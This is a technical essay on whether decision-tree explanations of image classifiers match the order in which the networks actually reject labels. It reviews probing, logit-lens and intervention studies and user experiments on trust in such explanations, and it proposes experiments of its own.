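To fit a label tree to a network's output, we give each node V the sum of the probabilities of the labels below it, P(V). The probability of a branch is the child's sum divided by the parent's. Along a path from the root V₀ through V₁, V₂ and so on to the leaf V_T, soft traversal multiplies these ratios:

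P(V₁)/P(V₀) × P(V₂)/P(V₁) × … × P(V_T)/P(V_{T−1}) = P(V_T)/P(V₀)

All the sums except the first and last cancel, because each appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator. The root contains all the labels, so P(V₀) = 1. The product is therefore the softmax probability of the label at the leaf. The derivation doesn't assume anything about which labels share a group, so it holds for every tree and every input.

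For the photograph with cat 0.40, dog 0.05, car 0.30 and truck 0.25, here are three trees that all lead to cat:

| Kept at the first step | Rejected at the first step | First branch | Second branch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | car, truck | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| cat, car | dog, truck | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| cat, truck | dog, car | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

According to the first tree, the hard part was ruling out the vehicles, and telling cat from dog was then easy. According to the second, dog and truck were rejected first, and the close decision was between cat and car.

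Four labels allow 15 trees with two branches at every node, and ten labels allow more than 34 million. All of them, including trees with random groups, would get a perfect agreement score. An exact conversion of the network into a tree doesn't establish that the network rejects labels in that order either, because a path through Aytekin's tree can end with every label still in the candidate set.

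### All the logits at once

A standard final layer does not reject labels in any order, because no label's logit depends on another's. Even the least likely label contributes to the softmax's divisor when the network calculates the probability of cat.

As with TreeView, the order of the tests in a sparse oblique tree or an induced hierarchy doesn't match any order in the network, because every test uses the same layer. An NBDT has a real order only if it makes the prediction itself by hard traversal, because the result at one node then determines which comparison comes next. With soft traversal, the order of the multiplications doesn't affect the result.

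A network can use the same tests as a decision tree without performing them in the tree's order. Li and colleagues describe the entropy net, a method from the early 1990s for turning a decision tree into a network. The first layer has one neuron for each test in the tree. The second has one for each leaf, which switches on when all the tests on the path to that leaf have the required results, and the third combines the leaves that share a label. For the arthropods in the first section, such a network would check the legs, the stinger and the eyes simultaneously, and the neuron for "fly" would respond to the combination. An explanation that rejected spider, then bee, then beetle would give the right reasons in an order that the network does not follow.

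If a network does reject labels in sequence, the sequence must run from layer to layer.

### Do broad groups separate first?

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues looked for such a sequence in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017). They studied convolutional networks, which detect patterns by passing small filters over an image. For networks trained on the thousand labels of ImageNet, they fitted a linear probe, a separate classifier used to measure what information a layer contains, to the activations of one layer at a time. Probes on early layers separated broad groups of labels almost as well as the network's output did, but separating similar labels required deeper layers.

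Most label trees show this order, but part of the effect is arithmetic. A correct label is always in the correct group, so group accuracy can never be lower than label accuracy. Suppose a probe on an early layer picks the correct one of our four labels 40% of the time and each wrong label 20% of the time. It then picks the correct group 60% of the time. If a probe on a later layer picks the correct label 85% of the time and each wrong label 5% of the time, it picks the correct group 90% of the time. Group accuracy is higher than label accuracy at both layers, although neither probe confuses cat with dog any more than with truck.

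In this example, however, accuracy for groups still rises by 30 points between the two layers. Alsallakh and colleagues found that group accuracy was already close to its final level in the early layers, which the arithmetic doesn't explain. Their result is good evidence that these networks contain the broad distinctions in earlier layers than the fine ones.

The order has exceptions. Images of ping-pong balls and horizontal bars, which have simple features, were easier to classify from the middle layers of GoogLeNet, one of the networks, than from its output. No neuron responded clearly more to the group "devices" than to everything else. Some neurons that responded to wheeled vehicles also responded to mammals, because they detected a pose that both share. A tree that groups cat with car might describe those neurons better than one that separates animals from vehicles.

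Alsallakh and colleagues also followed another network, AlexNet, during training. After one pass through the training images, it separated natural objects from artefacts, and narrower groups emerged later. The order in which a network learns distinctions doesn't establish the order in which it makes them when classifying an image. Similarly, a person who learned to tell animals from vehicles before learning the breeds of dogs may now recognise a poodle in a single step.

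### A decision tree for every layer

In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs* (Mouton and Davel, 2022), a separate decision tree describes each hidden layer. The networks were fully connected and used ReLUs. Mouton and Davel recorded the pattern of on and off neurons in one layer for each training image and fitted a tree that predicts the label from this pattern. For a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on 55,000 handwritten digits, the averages over three training runs were:

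| Hidden layer | Different patterns | Tests in the tree | Tree's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,739 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 52,265 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 26,357 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 5,236 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 7 | 161 | 9 | 97.85% |
| 10 | 196 | 9 | 97.81% |

The tree for every layer sorts the images into all ten labels. If labels dropped out from layer to layer, the early trees should separate only a few groups of digits and leave the rest to later layers. The number of tests does fall with depth, from thousands in the first layer, where nearly every image has its own pattern, to nine from the seventh layer on, which is the minimum for ten labels.

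The first layer's tree is highly accurate, but it has 4,682 tests and does most of the classifying itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network has identified the digit by that layer. The results also don't show that the network rejects labels in sequence. In the last layer's tree, the first test uses a neuron that is on only for zeros, so the path for any other digit begins by rejecting a single label, but this order comes from the algorithm that grew the tree. Mouton and Davel say that their trees only approximate the network's decisions.

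### Reading labels from an image transformer

Image transformers, such as the vision transformer in the Cluster Paths experiments, allow a more direct method. They represent each patch of an image by a list of numbers, and an additional list, the class token, collects information for the prediction. A series of blocks updates all the lists, and the final layer calculates the logits from the class token. The blocks don't change the length of the lists, so we can apply the final layer after any block to get a full set of logits. Researchers first used this technique, the logit lens, on language models.

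Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied it to both the class token and the patches of seven image transformers. They scored each readout by the rank of the correct label:

score = 1 − (number of labels ahead of the correct one ÷ total number of labels)

If 50 of a thousand labels rank ahead of the correct one, the score is 0.95. The average score rose from block to block in all seven models, so on average fewer labels remained ahead of the correct one. This fits the idea of a shrinking candidate set, but the score doesn't show which labels fell behind first.

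We could use the same readouts to answer that question. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) ranks every word in the vocabulary at every layer of a model that accepts images and text. If we ranked a thousand labels instead, we could note the layer at which each wrong label permanently drops out of, say, the top 100. If car and truck dropped out at block 4 and dog at block 9, the readouts would support a tree that rejects the vehicles first.

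A candidate set defined like this would still be a simplification, because a label rejected at the class token can still rank first at a patch in the same block. In the last block of one of the transformers that Vilas and colleagues tested, the correct label ranked first at 61% of the patches, and another label ranked first at the other 39%. In all seven models, the share of images with at least one patch where the correct label ranked first was higher than the network's accuracy.

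Labels also don't take the lead at a fixed depth. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) trained an image transformer further on blurred photographs. Its accuracy on strongly blurred photographs rose from 65% to as much as 75%, and the correct label took the lead in an earlier layer on average. They recorded the first layer where this happened, so the label may have lost the lead in a later one.

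Networks don't always distinguish broad categories first. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) reports that early layers of image transformers mainly represent colours and textures, and later ones objects and animals. This progression from simple to complex features need not follow any grouping of the labels. Fur and green fields may both be detectable early, but fur suggests an animal, while a green field fits a cow or a tractor equally well.

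*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes a case that reverses the order of a tree that rejects the wrong categories first and the wrong scenes second. The researchers measured how well the readout for the right answer predicted whether a model would recognise a scene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the model InternVL, the readout for the specific scene already scored 0.63 in the first layer, while the readout for the broader category started near chance and reached 0.85 only around layers 25 to 28.

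All these readouts share a weakness. The final layer's weights fit the output of the last block, and earlier blocks may store the same information in a different form, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. If a readout gives all the labels similar logits, the network may not have separated them yet, or we may be reading the activations in the wrong format. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a refinement called the tuned lens, which learns a translation for each layer and applies it before the final weights. This makes the early readouts more accurate, but like a probe, it adds a trained component that isn't part of the network.

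### Training can impose the order

Some researchers train networks to separate broad groups first. Alsallakh and colleagues trained AlexNet with extra outputs on its early layers, the first of which chose among three groups, and removed these outputs after training. The correct label was missing from the network's top five choices for 13.0% of images, down from 19.6%.

*HCL-FF* (2026) clusters the labels of a trained classifier into groups, much as in an induced hierarchy, and assigns finer groups to deeper layers. In the resulting network, deeper layers are better at finer distinctions. Two comparison methods, which require every layer to choose among all the labels, were more accurate on single labels in the early layers and less accurate on broad groups. So the broad-to-fine order depends at least partly on what the early layers are trained to do.

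The best depth for predicting broad groups can also be surprisingly late. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) trained a 12-layer image transformer to predict a bird's order, family and species at three different depths. Predicting the order at layer 8 gave better results than at layer 6 or 10. The paper suggests that at layer 6 the network hasn't yet developed the visual features it needs to predict even the order, the broadest of the three groups.

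For a network trained like this, a tree with the same groups is much more likely to show the order in which the network itself rejects labels. Most of the trees in the earlier sections describe networks trained without the groups or, in the case of a retrained NBDT, with the groups used only at the output.

### What a probe can find and what the network uses

Even a clear order in the probes wouldn't prove that the network rejects labels in that order. Suppose a hidden layer has five neurons. One is on for all animals, and the others each detect one of our four labels. The final layer gives the first neuron a weight of zero and calculates each logit from the matching detector. A probe will separate animals from vehicles perfectly using the first neuron, but the network doesn't use that neuron, so switching it off won't change any logit.

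Vilas and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. They trained probes to identify the label from each patch at each layer of an image transformer, and in some layers the probes were more accurate than the logit lens. They then removed patches in the order of the probes' scores and measured how the network's accuracy changed. The scores did not significantly predict which patches mattered for its accuracy.

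The logit lens uses the network's own final weights, so it is less likely to find something the network ignores. But *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that later layers may overwrite the leading candidate, and that information the network relies on may never appear near the top of a readout. So a label can look rejected at layer 5 while the activations still contain evidence that will restore it at layer 8.

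To find out what a network uses, we have to change it. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained a probe to estimate how far away each patch of a scene is, then removed from the activations the one direction the probe reads. The error in the estimated distance rose by up to 165%, while removing any other direction changed it by less than 1%. This confirms that the probe had found the right direction, but Sanghavi measured the effect on the distance estimate, not on the predicted label. When Sanghavi altered the direction instead of removing it, later layers partly reconstructed the original signal. So if we erase the signal for "not a vehicle" in one layer and nothing happens, the next layer may have restored it.

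Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured the effect on the prediction. They wanted to know when an image classifier commits to a misleading cue, such as a watery background behind a land bird. For each image, they made a copy without the cue and ran both through the network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, let the network finish, and calculated how much of the cue's effect had disappeared:

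withdrawability = (logit with cue − logit after replacement) ÷ (logit with cue − logit without cue)

The logit is for the label predicted from the original image. Suppose it is 5 with the cue and 3 without it. If replacing the activations at an early layer gives 3.2, the withdrawability is 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer gives 4.8, the withdrawability is 0.1, and replacing activations at the cue's original location can no longer remove its effect, which Wang and Lu call lock-in. Lock-in occurred in 86% to 93% of cases, typically between 57% and 66% of the way through the network, though the depth varied considerably from image to image.

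Lock-in comes closer than any probe measurement to showing when a prediction becomes fixed. But it doesn't mark the point where a label is rejected, because the information has by then spread to other parts of the image, and replacing the activations there too might still reverse the prediction. The two main datasets also have only two labels each, so only one label can be rejected and there is no order to find.

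### Are labels rejected or overtaken?

A label can lose because the evidence counts against it or because the evidence favors its rivals. An explanation by rejection suggests the first. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, tested which of these happens in two language models, where the labels are the possible next words or parts of words.

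They examined the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately. Such a layer adds up thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Each of these small updates adds a certain amount to a word's logit, its score for that word. Geva and colleagues looked at the ten largest updates in a layer at two kinds of moment: when the final answer took the lead for good, and when the leading word lost its place. The average scores were:

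| Model | Word | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLM | takes the lead | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | loses the lead | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |
| GPT2 | takes the lead | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT2 | loses the lead | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

Words that lost the lead had mean scores close to zero. The updates had not pushed them down overall, so other words must have overtaken them. Winning words received a strong push from a few updates. Geva and colleagues conclude that these layers work mainly by promoting words rather than eliminating them. The last few layers are an exception, because the leading word receives large negative scores there.

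The evidence is stronger for GPT2 than for WikiLM, where even the winning words had a mean score near zero. Zero is also a problematic dividing line between promotion and elimination, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Adding 2 to the logit of cat has the same effect on the probabilities as subtracting 2 from all the others. A label can also have a positive score while its probability falls. If four labels start with equal logits and an update adds 1 to cat and 3 to dog, the probability of cat falls from 0.25 to 0.11. The distinction between promotion and elimination therefore describes how the layers calculate the logits, and the output probabilities don't show it.

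Geva and colleagues also strengthened ten vectors in GPT2 that promote harmless words. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, compared with 46.9% for a filter that banned certain words. So promoting some words is an effective way to suppress others, but this doesn't prove that the unaltered model normally suppresses words this way.

It is unclear how far the result applies to image classifiers. Geva and colleagues studied two language models and left out the attention layers, which move information between positions. Vilas and colleagues found vectors in image transformers that promote particular labels, but they recorded only the most similar vector for each label, so they would have missed vectors that suppress it. Hesse and colleagues' work on absent concepts suggests that elimination also occurs, since a spaniel's snout lowers the score for Irish setter. A network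 may well use both promotion and elimination. If vehicle labels score lower than animal labels only because the evidence for animals is strong, "rejected because it has no wheels" is the wrong reason, even when the tree rejects the vehicles at the right point.

### Classifiers that do eliminate

Some classifiers reject labels one after another by design. Platt, Cristianini and Shawe-Taylor (2000), in *Large Margin DAGs for Multiclass Classification*, combine many small classifiers that each compare two labels. The procedure starts with a list of all the labels, compares the first with the last, and removes the loser. It repeats this until one label is left.

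With the list cat, dog, car, truck, a photograph of a cat should go through the comparisons cat–truck, cat–car and cat–dog. Each comparison removes one label. Four labels need six pairwise classifiers and three comparisons per photograph, while a thousand labels need 499,500 classifiers and 999 comparisons per photograph.

This order is real because each result determines the next comparison. If truck had won the first comparison, cat would have left the list, and the next comparison would have been dog against truck. But the order may not be informative, because it depends on how someone arranged the list. Truck may be rejected first simply because it was at the end.

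Researchers have also prompted language models to answer multiple-choice questions by elimination. *MM-PoE* (Chakrabarty and Pal, 2024) extends a text-only method by Ma and Du to questions about images. The model first scores every option, and the procedure masks those with below-average scores. The model then rescores the remaining options and picks the best. If the scores were the probabilities in our example, the average would be 0.25, so the first step would reject only dog.

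In the main comparison, the method's accuracy on four-option questions was between 26.5% and 28.2%, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. It beat the best of five other scoring methods in only two of four tests. The models were small even for 2024, so these figures are weak evidence of what current models could achieve. The models also couldn't completely ignore the masked options, which still influenced the second round of scores after the procedure had rejected them. So when the procedure rejects an option, the model itself hasn't necessarily rejected it.

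### An experiment that would confirm the order

The pairwise classifiers suggest a test for an ordinary network. If the network rejects the vehicles first and then chooses between cat and dog, changing the outcome of the first step should change the second. None of the studies above tests this for a label tree. Hada and colleagues came closest when they altered activations to force a label, but they changed all the steps on a path together.

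Suppose the logits for a photograph are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for both vehicles. At a middle layer, we find the part of the activations that separates animals from vehicles. We replace this part with its value from a photograph of a truck, leave everything else alone, and let the network finish. Two possible results are:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Truck | Cat minus dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
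| Unaltered network | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Changed, labels scored side by side | 1 | −1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Changed, second step depends on first | 0 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The network now predicts a vehicle in both cases, so a change in the predicted label isn't enough to confirm the order. The gap between the cat and dog scores distinguishes the two cases. If the network scores the labels side by side, both animals' scores fall together and the gap remains. If the choice between cat and dog depends on first rejecting the vehicles, the gap should shrink or vanish, and the later layers should begin to separate car from truck.

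We then need the reverse test. Changing the part of the network that separates cat from dog should not affect the decision between animals and vehicles. If each change affects the other decision, the two depend on each other and neither comes first.

The replacement values should come from real photographs, as in Wang and Lu's experiment, because arbitrary values could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the order. We should hold the change in place through several layers, in case the network reconstructs the original signal, and check that random changes of the same size have no such effect. We should also repeat the experiment with a rival tree, such as the one that first separates cat and car from dog and truck. If the rival tree passes too, the experiment hasn't shown that the network follows the first tree's order.

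## Do people understand predictions better with these explanations?

Readers could find a path useless even if it matched the order in which the network rejected labels, and they could find a false path convincing. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether these explanations help people understand predictions. Wan and colleagues ran three surveys on their neural-backed decision trees, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues interviewed practitioners who used weights of evidence. Larger experiments have since tested related kinds of explanation.

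### Finding the wrong prediction

Wan and colleagues count a model as interpretable if a person can check its predictions and notice a serious mistake. In their first survey, each participant saw three CIFAR-10 photographs and had to pick the one the model had misclassified. The survey hid the final predictions. One version showed saliency maps and class probabilities, and the other showed the path through the label tree without its last step, such as "Animal (90%), Mammal (95%)". People found the mistake in 237 of 600 responses with the path and 87 of 600 with the saliency maps.

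Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better. But if each response picked one photograph out of three, guessing would have been right about 200 times. People with the path were right 39.5% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, while people with saliency maps did far worse than chance, with only 87 correct answers. A saliency map usually highlights the main object whether or not the label is right, which would explain a result near 200 but not 87. Something in that version must have steered people away from the mistake, and this accounts for most of the threefold difference.

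The test also put the tree at a disadvantage, because about 37% of the tree's mistakes occur at the last step, which the survey hid. If the tree mistakes a dog for a cat at that step, all the steps shown are correct. Assuming the survey's photographs were typical, about 222 of the 600 responses involved such mistakes, and guessing would have got 74 of them right. The other 163 correct answers would then have come from the 378 responses where the mistake was visible, a success rate of 43%. Some group names may also have been unhelpful. One node in a CIFAR-10 tree from the same type of network had the options "placental" and "vertebrate", although every placental mammal is a vertebrate.

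The comparison with saliency maps leaves several things uncontrolled. The path contains words, and anyone can see that "animal" is wrong for a photograph of a truck without knowing how the tree works. It also contains branch probabilities, so people could have picked the photograph with the lowest percentage. A fairer control would have shown only the broad group of the network's prediction and its probability. The two explanations also came from different models, which make some different mistakes.

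### Trust in a tree that is often wrong

For the second survey, Wan and colleagues blurred the photographs so heavily that people had to rely on the models. Without help, 163 of 600 responses were correct (27%). Another version offered two predictions for each photograph, one from the tree with its path and one from an ordinary network with a saliency map. The two always disagreed:

| Prediction | Share of photographs where it was right | Responses that followed it |
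|---|---|---|
| Tree, with path | 30% | 312 (52%) |
| Network, with saliency map | 30% | 167 (28%) |
| Neither | – | 119 (20%) |

(The counts add up to 598.) Accuracy rose to 255 of 600, or 42.5%. This doesn't show that the explanations helped, because nobody saw the two predictions without explanations. The two predictions are useful on their own, since they include the right label 60% of the time. People did use some judgement, because choosing between the models at random would have given only about 180 right answers.

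Wan and colleagues take the 52% as a sign of improved trust. But the tree was right for only about 180 of the 600 responses, so at least 130 of the 312 responses that followed it were wrong. If people had understood the tree better, they would have followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The survey results aren't broken down this way. The 52% could also have come from an explanation that made the tree more persuasive whether it was right or wrong.

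In the third survey, both models gave the same label, and participants chose which of the two "experts" to trust, or neither. Of the 374 people who chose one, 65.9% chose the tree, rising to 73.5% for misclassified photographs. Both experts were wrong about those photographs, so the best answer was "neither", but the percentages exclude everyone who gave it. Misplaced trust seems a more likely reason for the preference than the tree's path exposing the mistake, because the question was about trust.

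Developers can use the branch probabilities without trusting the tree's answer. Wan and colleagues looked for ImageNet photographs where one decision on the path was very uncertain and another very certain. Half of the photographs they display contain several objects that could each have supplied the label. This search may help find ambiguous labels in a dataset, but the evidence is a handful of examples, not a test with users.

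### Ten practitioners and a news classifier

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested whether people could use a sequence of rejections to answer questions. They recruited ten machine-learning practitioners with 1 to 20 years of experience, who rated their familiarity with weight of evidence at 0.9 out of 7 on average. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants thought aloud while using the tool on a random forest that sorted news articles into six sections of a website.

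In the second part of the study, participants answered questions of the form "Why didn't the model predict these labels?" and could switch between two explanation formats. The one-shot format compares the predicted label with the other five together, and the sequential format rejects the other five in steps. Seven of the ten participants answered accurately using the sequential format.

Readers can't use a one-shot explanation to answer such questions because it merges the alternatives. In the earlier example of an article classified as "business", the sequential explanation gave a weight of 3.74 for rejecting "world" and only 0.92 for rejecting "social media". The one-shot version gives a single total for "business" against everything else, so it doesn't show that "social media", with a probability of about 0.11, was a much more likely alternative than "world", with about 0.02.

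A one-shot explanation also merges each feature's evidence against the different labels. Suppose 40% of business articles contain a chart, compared with 10% of social media articles and 70% of world articles. If social media and world articles are equally common, 40% of the two combined contain a chart, so a chart has zero weight for business against both. Yet a chart favours business over social media (ln 4 = 1.39) and world over business (ln 1.75 = 0.56). A reader of the one-shot explanation would conclude that the chart was irrelevant.

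One participant called the sequential explanations a "story of how the prediction was made". Another said that without the steps they wouldn't have noticed which group of features separated two of the labels. Some of the more experienced participants distrusted the automatic choice of which labels to compare. Not everyone expected to use the tool in their own work, though some thought it would help them explain predictions to customers.

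Seven participants struggled with prior probabilities. On average, they spent a third of the tutorial on this topic, and most still ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. This is a problem for a method that shows the priors separately so that people don't neglect them. Even so, participants correctly answered questions in the main study where the priors mattered, perhaps by relying on the class probabilities the tool also displayed. Two others gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with a negative feature value. For example, an article with ten videos has a positive value for the number of videos, but the videos may still count against "business".

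The study had no comparison group, and seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%. The researchers also chose questions that people could answer precisely only with the sequential format, so the result doesn't show that the format is better for other purposes. They marked an answer correct if it identified, for example, a feature with a large weight. A correct answer therefore shows that someone could read the display, but not that the estimated weights accurately described the forest.

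### Evidence for every label

The house-price experiment by Le and colleagues was larger and had control groups. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. By design, the program was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw its recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence, but not which label it supported. The third saw the evidence for and against all three labels, without a recommendation. The table shows how often people chose the program's label:

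| Display | When the program was right | When it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | 8.3 points |
| Evidence without its label | 58.8% | 54.2% | 4.5 points |
| Evidence for all labels | 75.6% | 53.3% | 22.3 points |

The survey with blurred photographs lacks the last column. People who saw the evidence for every label were more selective about when they agreed with the program. They also gave somewhat better probability estimates and took no longer. However, no group saw a recommendation together with the evidence for all three labels, so part of the benefit may come from hiding the recommendation.

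The benefit also depends on how often the program is wrong. If people behaved the same way with a program that was right 90% of the time, they would respond appropriately (agreeing when it was right and disagreeing when it was wrong) in 77% of cases with a recommendation and 73% with the evidence for all labels. The two displays would do equally well at an accuracy of about 76%.

In a follow-up, Le and colleagues asked 95 people to explain their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence favoured "medium", with strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw the evidence for all labels chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". Showing the case against the alternatives can therefore also mislead people.

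In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found a smaller advantage. Their 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, most of them with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups. But people who received a recommendation needed less evidence to answer "yes", especially if it came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as those without any AI, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

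Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. But they estimate that people without AI leaned strongly towards "no", so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. Whether this does harm depends on which mistake is worse. The task also had only two possible answers, so participants had no sequence of rejections to follow.

In medicine, withholding the recommendation can make decisions worse. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment on urgent medical decisions. A summary of the patient's information improved decisions when it came with a recommendation, but the summary alone had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. Recommendations that conflicted with participants' first impressions often made them reconsider. An explanation that lists evidence but hides the predicted label may lose this benefit.

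Explanations that contrast a decision with alternatives may also help with some tasks and not others. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) cites a study of autonomous vehicles by Omeiza and colleagues. People who received contrastive explanations understood the vehicle no better than those who received ordinary "why" explanations, but were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss.

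### Following a path step by step

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a path. It evaluated four ways of explaining image classifiers with nearly 1,000 participants. One was ProtoTree, a decision tree that identifies birds by checking at each node whether part of the photograph resembles a stored image patch. Its 511 nodes and paths of up to ten steps overwhelmed people in pilot studies. Kim and colleagues therefore showed participants all but the last two of the model's decisions and let them make those two themselves, which led to one of four species. Paths through a large label tree can be just as long, so they may overwhelm people too.

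Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When shown four predictions with explanations, they picked the correct one only about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures combine results for different kinds of explanation, so they don't isolate the effect of a path. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking for finely graded ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the activation values that such classifiers use. Better questions might have produced better results. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and would give them up only for an accuracy 6.2% to 10.9% higher.

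### A test with a false tree

None of these experiments compared a true path with a plausible false one, so none can show whether the explanations helped people understand the predictions or only persuaded them. This comparison could be made with a tree like Hada and colleagues', which grouped bald eagle with speedboat and container ship.

Suppose interventions confirm that a network groups eagles with ships because of their similar backgrounds. One group of participants would see the true path, in which eagle stays with the ships until a late step. A second group would see a false path to the same label, in which eagle stays with the other birds. Both paths would have the same number of steps and the same probabilities. A third group would see only the predicted label, and a fourth would see the label, its closest rivals and their probabilities. Everyone would then predict the network's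 answers for new photographs, including one of an eagle on a road. People who understood the true path should expect the network to mislabel that photograph, while those who believed the false path should not.

The experiment should include a second network whose true groups look natural, so that whether a path is true varies separately from whether it looks plausible. Both networks should have realistic accuracy, and the experiment should record how often people follow each one when it is right and when it is wrong. If each person answered one question, each group would need about 390 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct predictions from 50% to 60%.

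If the fourth group did as well as the first, a list of close rivals would be enough without the tree. If people trusted the false path as much as the true one but predicted the network's answers less accurately with it, their trust would come from how natural the path looks.
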